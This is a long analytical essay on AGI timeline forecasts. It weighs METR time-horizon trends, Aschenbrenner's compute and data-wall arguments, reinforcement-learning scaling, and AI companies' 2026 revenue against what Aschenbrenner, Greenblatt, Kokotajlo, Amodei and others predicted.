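METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. METR's human testers start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, while most professionals know their projects well. Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

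SWE-bench is a benchmark in which a model fixes real software problems and automatic tests check the fixes. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers would have rejected half of the changes that passed, for poor quality or for breaking a project's conventions. A maintainer could correct some of those faults in minutes, so a rejected change can still be useful even though it is unfinished.

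METR tested models' judgement directly in its November update. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reported. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer to a researcher's job than fixing a bug with a known solution. Reinforcement learning is also hardest to apply to this kind of work, because nobody can check the answer quickly.

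Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's research intern can do some jobs that take a person a few days, but in November OpenAI reported that its agents' performance remains uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a model after training. An agent can therefore finish some jobs that take a person days and still fail at more than half of those that take two to four hours, which a single time horizon doesn't show.

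In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its general index of AI ability.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates for the same models. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. His estimate for the leading models on 1 September was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which implies that the internal figure was about 12 minutes.

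These ratios are probably too high. Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from Epoch AI's index, since METR had not measured them. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve shaped like GPT-5's, this alone would make the 80% horizon look five or six times too short. Correcting for it would reduce a 33-fold gap to about sixfold.

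The dispute with the sceptic turns on whether the gap is growing. A constant gap only causes a delay. Thirty-threefold is five doublings, so at four months each, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months, and a forecaster with a short timeline could live with that. METR's studies of other fields favour this reading, since horizons there rose exponentially too, but from different starting levels. Naam thinks the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continued for another year or two, the second sceptic would be right and METR's chart would tell forecasters little about AGI. A few months of data from one company can't settle it. (METR's trials of how much AI speeds up developers bear on the same question and come up later.)

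Greenblatt's condition depends on this more than Kokotajlo's does, because he specified realistic tasks. His deadline falls between early 2028 and early 2030, so it hasn't passed yet. AI has probably already passed his mark on METR's own tasks. If a model's success rate falls with task length the way GPT-5's does, it needs a 50% horizon of about 23 hours to succeed at eight-hour tasks 70% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is around 40 hours.

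OpenAI's 46% figure suggests that AI has a 50% horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) of perhaps two and a half hours on real research tasks. Reaching Greenblatt's 23-hour mark takes a little over three more doublings. AI will get there around the end of 2027 if each doubling takes four months, or in the autumn of 2028 if each takes seven. Greenblatt would have to lengthen his timeline only if the horizon on real tasks doubled more slowly than about once a year.

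His 3N rule is just as sensitive to the choice of tasks. He meant it for a case in which AI was far behind, but it can be used as a rough check in November 2026. Starting from METR's 40 hours, with a four-month doubling time, agents would reach 64 hours in less than three months, and the rule would put the median for AGI in mid-2027. Starting from two and a half hours, with the same doubling time, the median would be mid-2031.

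### Why the AI Futures Project gave the measure less weight

The AI Futures Project originally used time horizons to forecast its Automated Coder milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead called this method serviceable but said it had "huge weaknesses".

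The main problem is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. In April, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. The three forecasters doubted that any finite horizon was certain to be enough. A company's engineers maintain a codebase for as long as the company exists, and a model might complete year-long projects in a test and still be unable to replace them.

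They also pointed to a disagreement over the shape of the trend. If the doubling time stays at four months, eight more doublings take 32 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, eight take about 23 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The project's model measures growth against effective compute rather than calendar time, but it has the same problem, which is that people who agree about every result so far can differ by years about when AI will automate coding.

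In August the project therefore added two other ways to forecast the Automated Coder, based on coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. Its forecasters preferred coding uplift because they were much less uncertain about what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder.

When the measure was dropped, horizons were growing faster than Kokotajlo had required and all three methods gave similar dates, so the change is not grounds for suspicion. It does weaken his 2025 condition. If METR's trend broke in 2027, he could reasonably change his forecast less than he would have in 2025, and he has not said how much less. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) shortened the forecasts again in November. The biggest single reason was METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was making progress, not a time horizon.

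## Computing power and training data: Aschenbrenner's deadline and the pretraining slowdown

The inputs to AI are easier to project several years ahead than the abilities that time horizons measure, because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Aschenbrenner based his forecast on those inputs, and he named two ways they could fall short. Companies might run out of training text, and progress could then stall within a few years. Or growth in computing power might slow around 2030 before anyone had built AGI, in which case AGI could be far off.

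### From GPT-4 to 100,000 times more

Aschenbrenner starts from Epoch AI's estimates of how many arithmetic operations were used to train each model. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 operations in 2019, GPT-3 about 3 × 10^23 in 2020, and GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 in 2023. He puts the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs).

Better algorithms let a company reach the same performance with less computation, so they have a similar effect to more chips. The best public record comes from ImageNet, a test of image recognition. The computation needed for a given ImageNet score fell by about half an OOM a year from 2012 to 2021, and Epoch found a similar rate for language models. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms added another 1 to 2 OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

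Aschenbrenner thought 2 more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of raw computation were "very likely" by the end of 2027, since that would take a cluster of chips costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought nearly 3 were plausible, with a cluster costing more than $100 billion. He expected another 1 to 3 OOMs from better algorithms, with a best guess of 2. His best guess for the total was about 5 OOMs, or 100,000 times. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a company with 100,000 times as much effective compute could train an equivalent model in about a minute.

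Half an OOM a year from each source adds up to 4 OOMs, or 10,000 times, in four years. But GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so by the end of 2027 the trend will have run for nearly five years and reached about 4.8 OOMs, or some 60,000 times. Effective compute that stayed on the trendline would then be only a little below Aschenbrenner's best guess.

Aschenbrenner counted unhobbling on top of the 5 OOMs, though he admitted it is hard to put on the same scale. On a set of agent tasks run by METR, GPT-4's base model succeeded at 5%, the version OpenAI released at 20%, and a version with better training and tools at nearly 40%. He expected that models would also learn a company's background the way a new employee does, use a computer, and think for much longer before answering. He thought models in mid-2024 could make coherent use of a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning. He equated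 that with a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens with months. In the board game Hex, a researcher had found that 1.2 OOMs more thinking could replace 1 OOM more training. If language models behaved similarly, 4 OOMs more thinking might be worth about 3 OOMs more pretraining, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

This makes the forecast harder to test than it looks from the arithmetic. If pretraining fell short by 2 or 3 orders of magnitude, longer thinking by the models could make up the difference, and a reader in 2027 would have trouble telling whether the count was right.

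### Why the deadline falls around 2030

Aschenbrenner used to doubt short timelines. Nobody knew what AGI would take, so it seemed sensible to spread its probability over many decades. He changed his mind when he decided that the uncertainty should be spread over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute rather than over years. He expected an increase of more than 10 OOMs this decade, whereas Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, gave 1 to 1.5 a decade at its best.

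He argues that nobody can repeat this decade's growth, because much of it comes from changes that can happen only once:

- Companies have gone from spending about a million dollars on a model to planning clusters that cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion. That is close to the most that big businesses, or a national economy, can afford. Afterwards spending can grow only about as fast as the economy, at around 2% a year.
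- Chip designers have specialised their chips for AI and cut the precision of the arithmetic. Once a chip does nothing but AI, only the ordinary rate of improvement remains.
- AI companies have been hiring a growing share of the world's best technical people. When most of them already work on AI, research effort can't keep multiplying. He considers this the least certain of the three.

An estimate based on chipmaking capacity gives a similar date. If AI uses 5 to 10% of the most advanced capacity, and AI chip production grows 1.65-fold a year by displacing other products, AI will use all of that capacity in about five or six years. Further growth will then require new factories.

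A missed deadline can change a forecast much less than a slowdown in compute growth does. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI needs between 0 and 15 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-4 had in 2023, with every value equally likely. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year, companies will have covered 7 of the 15 by 2030, so she gives AGI a 47% chance of having arrived by then. If it hasn't, 8 OOMs remain. At the old pace, AGI would have a 12.5% chance of arriving in the following year, and her median would be 2034. If the pace drops to a quarter of an OOM a year, that chance falls to about 3% and her median moves to 2046.

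That makes "this decade or bust", as Aschenbrenner titled the argument, a serious commitment. He is fairly specific about what has to happen, since he defined AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher. He is less specific about the date. The title implies the end of the decade, but in the text he allows five to ten years from June 2024, and in his graph the slow period starts in the early 2030s. Readers could therefore set the deadline anywhere from 2030 to 2034. He also doesn't say what "a long way out" means in years. It would have been better to name a number of OOMs, since he argues that OOMs are what matter. If spending grows more slowly than he expected, he can fairly reply in 2030 that the scale-up hasn't finished.

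Benjamin Todd made a similar argument in *The case for AGI by 2030*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025. He attributes recent progress to larger base models, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software for running agents. He argues that money, chips, electricity and researchers will all become hard to keep multiplying at the same rate between about 2028 and 2032. Todd therefore describes two scenarios: either AI is good enough by about 2030 to drive its own progress, or progress slows and AGI becomes much less likely in any given year. Like Aschenbrenner, he gives a rough date but does not say how long a slowdown would delay AGI.

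Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether the growth can last that long, looking separately at electricity, chips, data and the delays that limit very large clusters. It concluded that a company could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, some 10,000 times GPT-4's, with electricity and chips as the tightest limits. Aschenbrenner's and Todd's arguments both depend on this conclusion. But the study gives no reason to think that 10,000 times is enough for AGI, and the limits on electricity and chips may loosen after 2030.

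### Running out of text

Data was the input Aschenbrenner worried about most. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* explains that companies had so far been limited mainly by how many chips they could get. But a larger model also needs more text, and people have written a limited amount.

Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the internet, holds over 100 trillion, but only about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Under the usual rule for pretraining, developers increase model size and the amount of data in equal proportion, so 100 times as much computation needs ten times as much data. A thousandfold increase in computation, which Aschenbrenner thought plausible by the end of 2027, needs about 32 times as much data. Starting from Llama 3, that is some 470 trillion tokens, or about 16 passes through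 the 30 trillion. In the research he cites, repeating the same text stops helping after roughly 16 passes. By this rough count, developers would reach the limit on useful data within the period his forecast covers.

Epoch's dates overlap with that. Fortune (2024) reported that Epoch's researchers had once expected high-quality text to run out in 2026. They later widened the forecast to between two and eight years from mid-2024, partly because developers had learned to get more out of the same data.

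Aschenbrenner wrote that because of this problem there was "a very real chance things stall out", in which case language models might matter as much as the internet "but we wouldn't get to truly crazy AGI". He guessed that the companies would find a way around it. A student reading a mathematics textbook stops to think, talks to friends and tries the exercises until the material makes sense, whereas a model in pretraining skims every page once. Synthetic data (text that AI systems generate for training), self-play and reinforcement learning are attempts to let a model learn more like the student. He compared this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which first imitated expert players and then became better than any of them by playing millions of games against itself. He said that finding an equivalent of this second step for language models was a key research problem.

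Aschenbrenner's caveat about data has a clearer consequence than his deadline, but it is harder to test. A stall would mean no AGI of the kind he forecast. But he doesn't say what would have to stop rising, for how long, or by when, so a reader in 2025 couldn't have used the essay to check whether the stall had begun. His phrase "a very real chance" could mean 10% or 40%. He also thought that solving the data problem might produce a jump in ability, so data made his forecast more uncertain in both directions.

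### Orion, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Many people thought the slowdown had begun. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that some employees found it no more reliable than GPT-4 at certain tasks, including coding. The same month Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and done as much as anyone to promote scaling. Aschenbrenner had dedicated his essay to him and opened its first chapter with his remark that models "just want to learn".

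At least one observer had expected the disappointment. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?*, a late-2024 essay examining Sutskever's claims, cites its author's prediction from that June that the next generation of models would be a smaller jump than GPT-4. The reasons included a year of marginal improvements, rumours from inside the companies, a shortage of good data and possible limits to predicting the next word. The author had also written that reinforcement learning with self-play "may totally work!"

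OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It took roughly ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4 and was very expensive to run, but it did worse at mathematics and coding than smaller models that OpenAI had trained to reason. GPT-5 followed in August and disappointed many users who had waited more than two years for a successor to GPT-4.

GPT-4.5 was likely to show a smaller gain even if the trend was intact, because it had about 1 OOM more raw computation than GPT-4, while GPT-4 had 1.5 to 2 OOMs more than GPT-3. The formula Gwern used implies that ten times more computation lowers a model's loss by only about 10%, and it doesn't predict how much improvement a user would notice from that reduction. The disappointment inside OpenAI is better evidence against short timelines, because the staff knew what they had expected from the money. But Ana and Ben, the two imaginary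 forecasters who disagreed about how much a stall would mean, could still interpret that disappointment quite differently.

GPT-5 is even weaker evidence. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train it than to train GPT-4.5, putting its effort into reinforcement learning instead, so its reception was hardly a test of what a larger pretraining run can do. GPT-5 also stayed close to the trend on METR's tasks.

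### What reinforcement learning buys

If pretraining was giving less, continued rapid progress depended on whether reinforcement learning could take over. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning scales badly. He separated two effects that companies tend to report together. Reinforcement learning makes a model somewhat better at a given length of reasoning, and it teaches the model to use much longer reasoning well, about 30 times longer in one of his examples. He attributed most of the improvement to the extra length.

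In the first reasoning models, reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the total cost of training. But letting a model reason for 30 times as long makes every question cost about 30 times as much to answer. Ord compared OpenAI's published curves and found that it took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning.

Ord expected only a modest slowdown at first and did not predict a halt. He thought scaling might matter roughly half as much as before. The computation used for reinforcement learning could grow roughly another tenfold before it matched pretraining, and he thought companies could afford about another tenfold after that.

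His argument supports Aschenbrenner's deadline better than it supports a wall. Raising spending on reinforcement learning from 1% of the cost of pretraining to equal cost is a hundredfold increase that a company can easily afford, but only once. After that, each tenfold increase requires a tenfold larger budget, at about the time budgets are reaching their own limit. Reinforcement learning therefore belongs on the list of one-time gains, along with spending, specialised chips and talent.

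The slowdown Ord expected has not appeared on METR's chart, where horizons grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. This does not refute his cost argument, because METR measures whether an agent completes a task, and companies may be achieving some of the growth through longer and more expensive runs, as Ord suggested they would.

*Most algorithmic progress is data progress* offers another view of how companies got past the shortage of text. It compares Llama 2, which Meta trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 is probably better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but there is no demand for that. AI companies also pay outside firms large sums for data. If better data accounts for much of what looks like algorithmic progress, two of Aschenbrenner's inputs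 are less independent than his count assumes. A company that ran out of ways to make or buy good data would also lose part of its half OOM a year from algorithms.

### Three replies

In response to claims that scaling has hit a wall, Amodei says that scaling was never only about pretraining. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, he described a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, before GPT-1, that clever techniques matter little compared with seven ingredients: raw computing power, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations numerically stable. Predicting the next word is one such objective, and earning rewards is another. He said that reinforcement learning was following the same pattern as pretraining, with scores on mathematics contests rising steadily as the amount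 of training multiplied.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, went further in a June 2025 talk. Asked what would convince him that the laws were failing, he said that it would take a lot, and that he mostly uses them to detect broken training runs. He said that when scaling had seemed to fail in the previous five years, the cause had usually been a mistake, such as a flaw in the network's design or in the precision of the arithmetic.

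This can be good reasoning. By Strevens's formula, a 90% belief in the laws falls only to 82% if the failed run had just an even chance of being set up properly. But if engineers audit the run and become 90% sure that the set-up was sound, the same failure should bring that belief down to 47%. Kaplan didn't say what audit, or how many months of failed repairs, would make him stop looking for mistakes. He has a very strong prior and a habit that has served him well, but he hasn't stated a condition for changing his mind.

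Sutskever is the one who changed his mind in public. In December 2024 he told a conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. A year later he told Patel that companies could no longer rely on scaling a known recipe and needed new research ideas again. He estimated that systems that learn as well as people do were five to 20 years away. By then he was running Safe Superintelligence, which had far less computing power than OpenAI or Google, so he had a commercial reason to think that new ideas would matter more than scale, while Amodei has a commercial reason to think the opposite.

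### A prediction kept or a condition escaped

The argument that advocates of short timelines kept to their prediction rests on what they wrote before the method changed. In a June 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner wrote that pretraining on scraped text would run into trouble, that companies would try to get around this with reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and that "a small amount of RL" might be enough to teach a model to plan and correct its own errors over long stretches of reasoning. Three months later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 scorecard of his forecasts, quotes the passage on longer thinking and calls his method of counting orders of magnitude "unusually well calibrated". In Lakatos's terms, the repair to the scaling programme was progressive, because it led to a new prediction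 that came true.

The opposing case starts from Aschenbrenner's 5 OOMs, which applied to base models, the product of pretraining. He expected base models to deliver a second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, with unhobbling adding further gains, often for a fraction of the computation. By early 2025 pretraining was no longer producing visible jumps of that size, and companies had moved to reinforcement learning, which has its own, less favourable scaling curve. An advocate who calls both methods "scaling" can keep the theory if either one fails. Amodei's list of seven ingredients is so broad that almost any successful training method would fit it, and somebody could add an eighth if reinforcement learning stalled.

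I think the first case is stronger for Aschenbrenner. He published both the problem and the likely solutions in advance, and even the sceptical *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall?* had made an exception for reinforcement learning in the same month. Amodei's claim deserves somewhat less credit because his hypothesis was so broad that it ruled out much less. Anyone who had expected AGI soon from larger pretraining runs alone should have lengthened their timeline in the winter of 2024–25, and could then have shortened it again as evidence for the new method came in. The label "scaling" made it easy to skip both revisions.

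Progress in 2026 shows, more narrowly, that AI as a whole had not stalled. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Aschenbrenner's list of ways he could be wrong included models getting stuck as "merely expert chatbots". That possibility is hard to reconcile with agents that complete a week-long software task or prove such a theorem.

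It is weaker evidence about Sutskever's position. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and proofs in a formal language are the clearest example. Someone who thinks current methods will master everything checkable and then struggle with the rest would also have expected a year like 2026. METR's finding that models still design poor evaluations fits that view, though the view needs a date by which the struggle should be obvious. The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds, because Aschenbrenner had called getting around the data wall a research problem, and companies solved enough of it to have something new to scale.

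Some doubters now expect shorter timelines. Patel had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their usefulness at work. He still thinks so, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) defended his new essay predicting superintelligence by 2030. His reason was that AI could speed up its own development.

### Aschenbrenner's dates since 2024

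Aschenbrenner's own dates have hardly changed. On 24 November 2026 he sent his hedge fund's investors a letter of more than 160 pages, which predicts full superintelligence in 2028, according to *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026). Before then, he expects Claude to fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, according to *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He also estimates that 2027 will bring between two and six years of progress at the 2024 rate, with a median of about three, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026).

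| | June 2024 essay | November 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | about 1 OOM a year | about 1 OOM a year so far, now faster |
| AI does the work of AI researchers | "strikingly plausible" by 2027 | superhuman automated researchers by the end of 2027 |
| Superintelligence | perhaps a year after AGI | 2028 |
| Limits on chips and construction | slow growth after the early 2030s | AI and robots start to loosen them from 2028 |

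By Aschenbrenner's own figures in the letter, effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, split evenly between hardware and algorithms. That matches the trend he drew in 2024. From GPT-4's release to November 2026, the growth comes to about 3.7 orders of magnitude. At the same pace, the 100,000-fold increase would arrive in early 2028, a few months late. Aschenbrenner now thinks that AI is speeding up algorithmic research and has multiplied the overall pace by 1.5 to 2. If so, the increase would arrive between July and October 2027.

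Other parts of the 2024 forecast also came true. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a list from Stephen Witt's *New Yorker* profile, which includes AI outperforming people with doctorates at intellectual tasks and spending on AI infrastructure rivalling the American defence budget. Being right about the spending is awkward for Aschenbrenner, because it means companies are using up the largest of the one-time gains about as fast as he said they would, and his deadline is approaching on schedule.

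Keeping the same date is reasonable if events went roughly as expected, but Aschenbrenner has become more confident in it. In 2024 he considered AGI by 2027 plausible, with large error bars. Now he names months. *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I* reports that he told the *New Yorker* that 2027 is the last year in which anything will feel "a little normal". Yet he concedes in the letter that he assumed the automation curve behind those months rather than fitting it to data. He also accepts that researchers with AI can write 50 times as much code but run only about twice as many experiments, because experiments need scarce chips. Algorithmic progress therefore depends partly on computing power, which strengthens the case that both would slow together after 2030.

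Aschenbrenner's fund lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, after bets on AI stocks made with borrowed money went wrong in July. The loss is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, since the fund's hedges failed at the same time and he had never named share prices as something that would change his mind. Dina reports that he then stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and began looking for a chief risk officer. He did not change his AGI forecast, and in his letter he predicted AI company revenues consistent with it, but he was writing to investors whose money he wanted to keep.

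The automation figures for June and November 2027 are still the most specific thing he has published. They consist of a quantity and two thresholds, and the first date is about half a year away. Outsiders will depend on Anthropic for the measurement, and he hasn't said what he would conclude if Claude were doing 20% of the work in June.

The last row of the table could give Aschenbrenner a way to avoid the 2030 deadline. He expects that from 2028 AI will help to design chips and robots will help to build data centres, so that computing power can grow beyond today's physical limits. If AGI comes by then, this growth follows from it. But if AGI hasn't come by 2031 and moderately capable AI has kept chip production growing quickly, he could say that the slow period hasn't started and that the deadline never applied. He could rule that out now by restating the deadline as a number of OOMs.

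## Revenue and investment

Companies can keep multiplying their computing power only while somebody pays for it, so several forecasters have also predicted AI's revenue. Amodei said in his February 2026 interview with Patel that a company without revenue couldn't raise money, and so couldn't buy more computing power for the following year. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computation for research and development, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Its revenue for those six months was $16.3 billion.

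Revenue is also harder to inflate than a benchmark score. A company can train a model on problems like those in the benchmark, but customers who pay by usage will stop paying if the model doesn't help them. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in that half-year came from businesses that paid this way, and many of them could leave with little or no notice.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of a model's ability because it also depends on price and adoption. If the price of a given ability falls by 90%, customers have to buy ten times as much for revenue to stay level. Businesses also take time to adopt anything new, so a model could be good enough to do a job a year or more before its maker earns much from it.

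### What forecasters said in advance

In his June 2024 essay, Aschenbrenner forecast that a large technology company would have about $100 billion in yearly AI revenue by 2026. In a footnote to his November 2025 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt expected that by the start of May 2027 "annualized AI company revenue will be around $100 billion" (annualized means current revenue scaled up to a full year). Amodei told Patel he found it hard to see "that there won't be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030".

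All three men made predictions, but none said how he would change his AGI forecast if his prediction failed. Amodei came closest by describing the slowest case he found plausible, in which powerful AI arrives in 2028, with revenue in the low hundreds of billions of dollars, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. If AI companies' revenue is still a few hundred billion dollars in 2030, growth will have been slower than in that case. He did not say whether he would attribute the shortfall to the technology or to its customers.

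Greenblatt thought that slow progress in 2026 might cause serious financial trouble for AI companies. But he guessed that investment would stay high even if progress was somewhat slower than he expected, so continued investment alone would give him little reason to shorten his timeline.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earned

Amodei said Anthropic's annualized revenue went from zero to $100 million during 2023, to $1 billion during 2024, and to $9 or $10 billion during 2025. He guessed that this tenfold yearly growth would slow somewhat in 2026.

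In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public. The figures below come from two 2026 reports on it by Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The adjusted margin leaves out pay in shares and charitable contributions.

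| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | about $4.7 billion | loss of about $1.7 billion | −13% |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | profit of $974 million | 19% |
| July to September | $17 billion | loss of $567 million | 15% |

Anthropic also reported net losses of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Most of this was an accounting charge, recorded because notes it had issued that investors can convert into shares had become more valuable. The losses grew because investors valued the company more highly, so they are not evidence that its business was failing.

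Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter mainly because it had to buy computing power at short notice, which costs much more than reserving it years ahead, and because it took a $2 billion charge for matching its employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. If Anthropic had kept its prices without losing any business, third-quarter growth would have been about 52%, so lower prices explain little of the slowdown. Growth of 47% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year, but most of the third quarter's growth seems to have come early in the quarter. Annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s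 revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026), and revenue for the whole quarter was equivalent to $68 billion a year.

OpenAI's accounts look worse. In 2024 it lost $5 billion, with about $4 billion of revenue and $9 billion of spending, according to Wildeford's *AI is probably not a bubble*. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50% on the quarter before, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. But its operating loss for the quarter was about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), so it spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. The projections Wildeford quotes had put its loss for all of 2026 at $17 billion.

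Outsiders can also get revenue badly wrong. At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Later reports put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), it was no higher at the end of November than two months before, and the company was nearly 20% below its own projections for the quarter. Quarterly revenue is a safer measure, particularly once a company has to publish it.

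Even a correct annualized revenue figure can mislead when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic entered 2026 with annualized revenue of $10 billion, but it had taken in only about $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

Investors continued to fund Anthropic in 2026. The company raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion. In November it raised a record $81.3 billion by listing its shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then used an option to buy more shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). This money makes a funding shortage less likely to slow Anthropic's scaling in the next year or two. The investment is much weaker evidence about AGI, because an investor could buy the shares expecting only a very profitable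 software company.

### How the forecasts turned out

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | about $100 billion a year at one large technology company by 2026 | Anthropic at about $68 billion and OpenAI at about $50 billion in the autumn |
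| *AI 2027* | largest AI company at $38 billion in September 2026 | Anthropic at about $65 billion |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic at $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Todd | leading AI companies at $225 billion by the end of 2026 | probably too high |
| Greenblatt | about $100 billion across AI companies by May 2027 | reached by July 2026 |
| Amodei | trillions before 2030 | not yet due |

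Aschenbrenner's forecast looks too high for the two specialist companies. Google and Microsoft are harder to score because they sell AI inside other products.

Revenue reached Greenblatt's $100 billion figure about ten months early. If he had made revenue a condition for changing his mind, he would have had to shorten his timeline, though it is hard to say by how much. The comparison with *AI 2027* is a reason not to shorten it by much. Anthropic was earning about 70% more than the scenario's leading company in September, while AI progress overall was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's speed. Customers evidently pay more for a given level of ability than *AI 2027* assumed. Part of the surprise was therefore about the market for AI, and forecasters would be overreacting if they treated all of it as progress toward AGI.

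Todd thought he might have been too optimistic only about revenue, and even that result may fall within the range he gave. In his two clear misses, he expected progress to be slower than it was. For example, he forecast that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd found that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

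His scoring is good evidence that people underestimated AI over those 18 months. It is less useful for judging forecasts of AGI itself, because most of the questions were about benchmarks and sales. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one.

### Slow adoption as an excuse

Patel dismissed slow adoption as an excuse, telling Amodei that "diffusion is cope". He argued that AI should be easier to take on than a new employee, because it can read all of a company's files and messages in minutes and copies can share what they know. Hiring a person is also risky because the employer doesn't know them, whereas a company that has tested a model can run as many copies as it likes. Yet businesses hire people despite these difficulties, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year.

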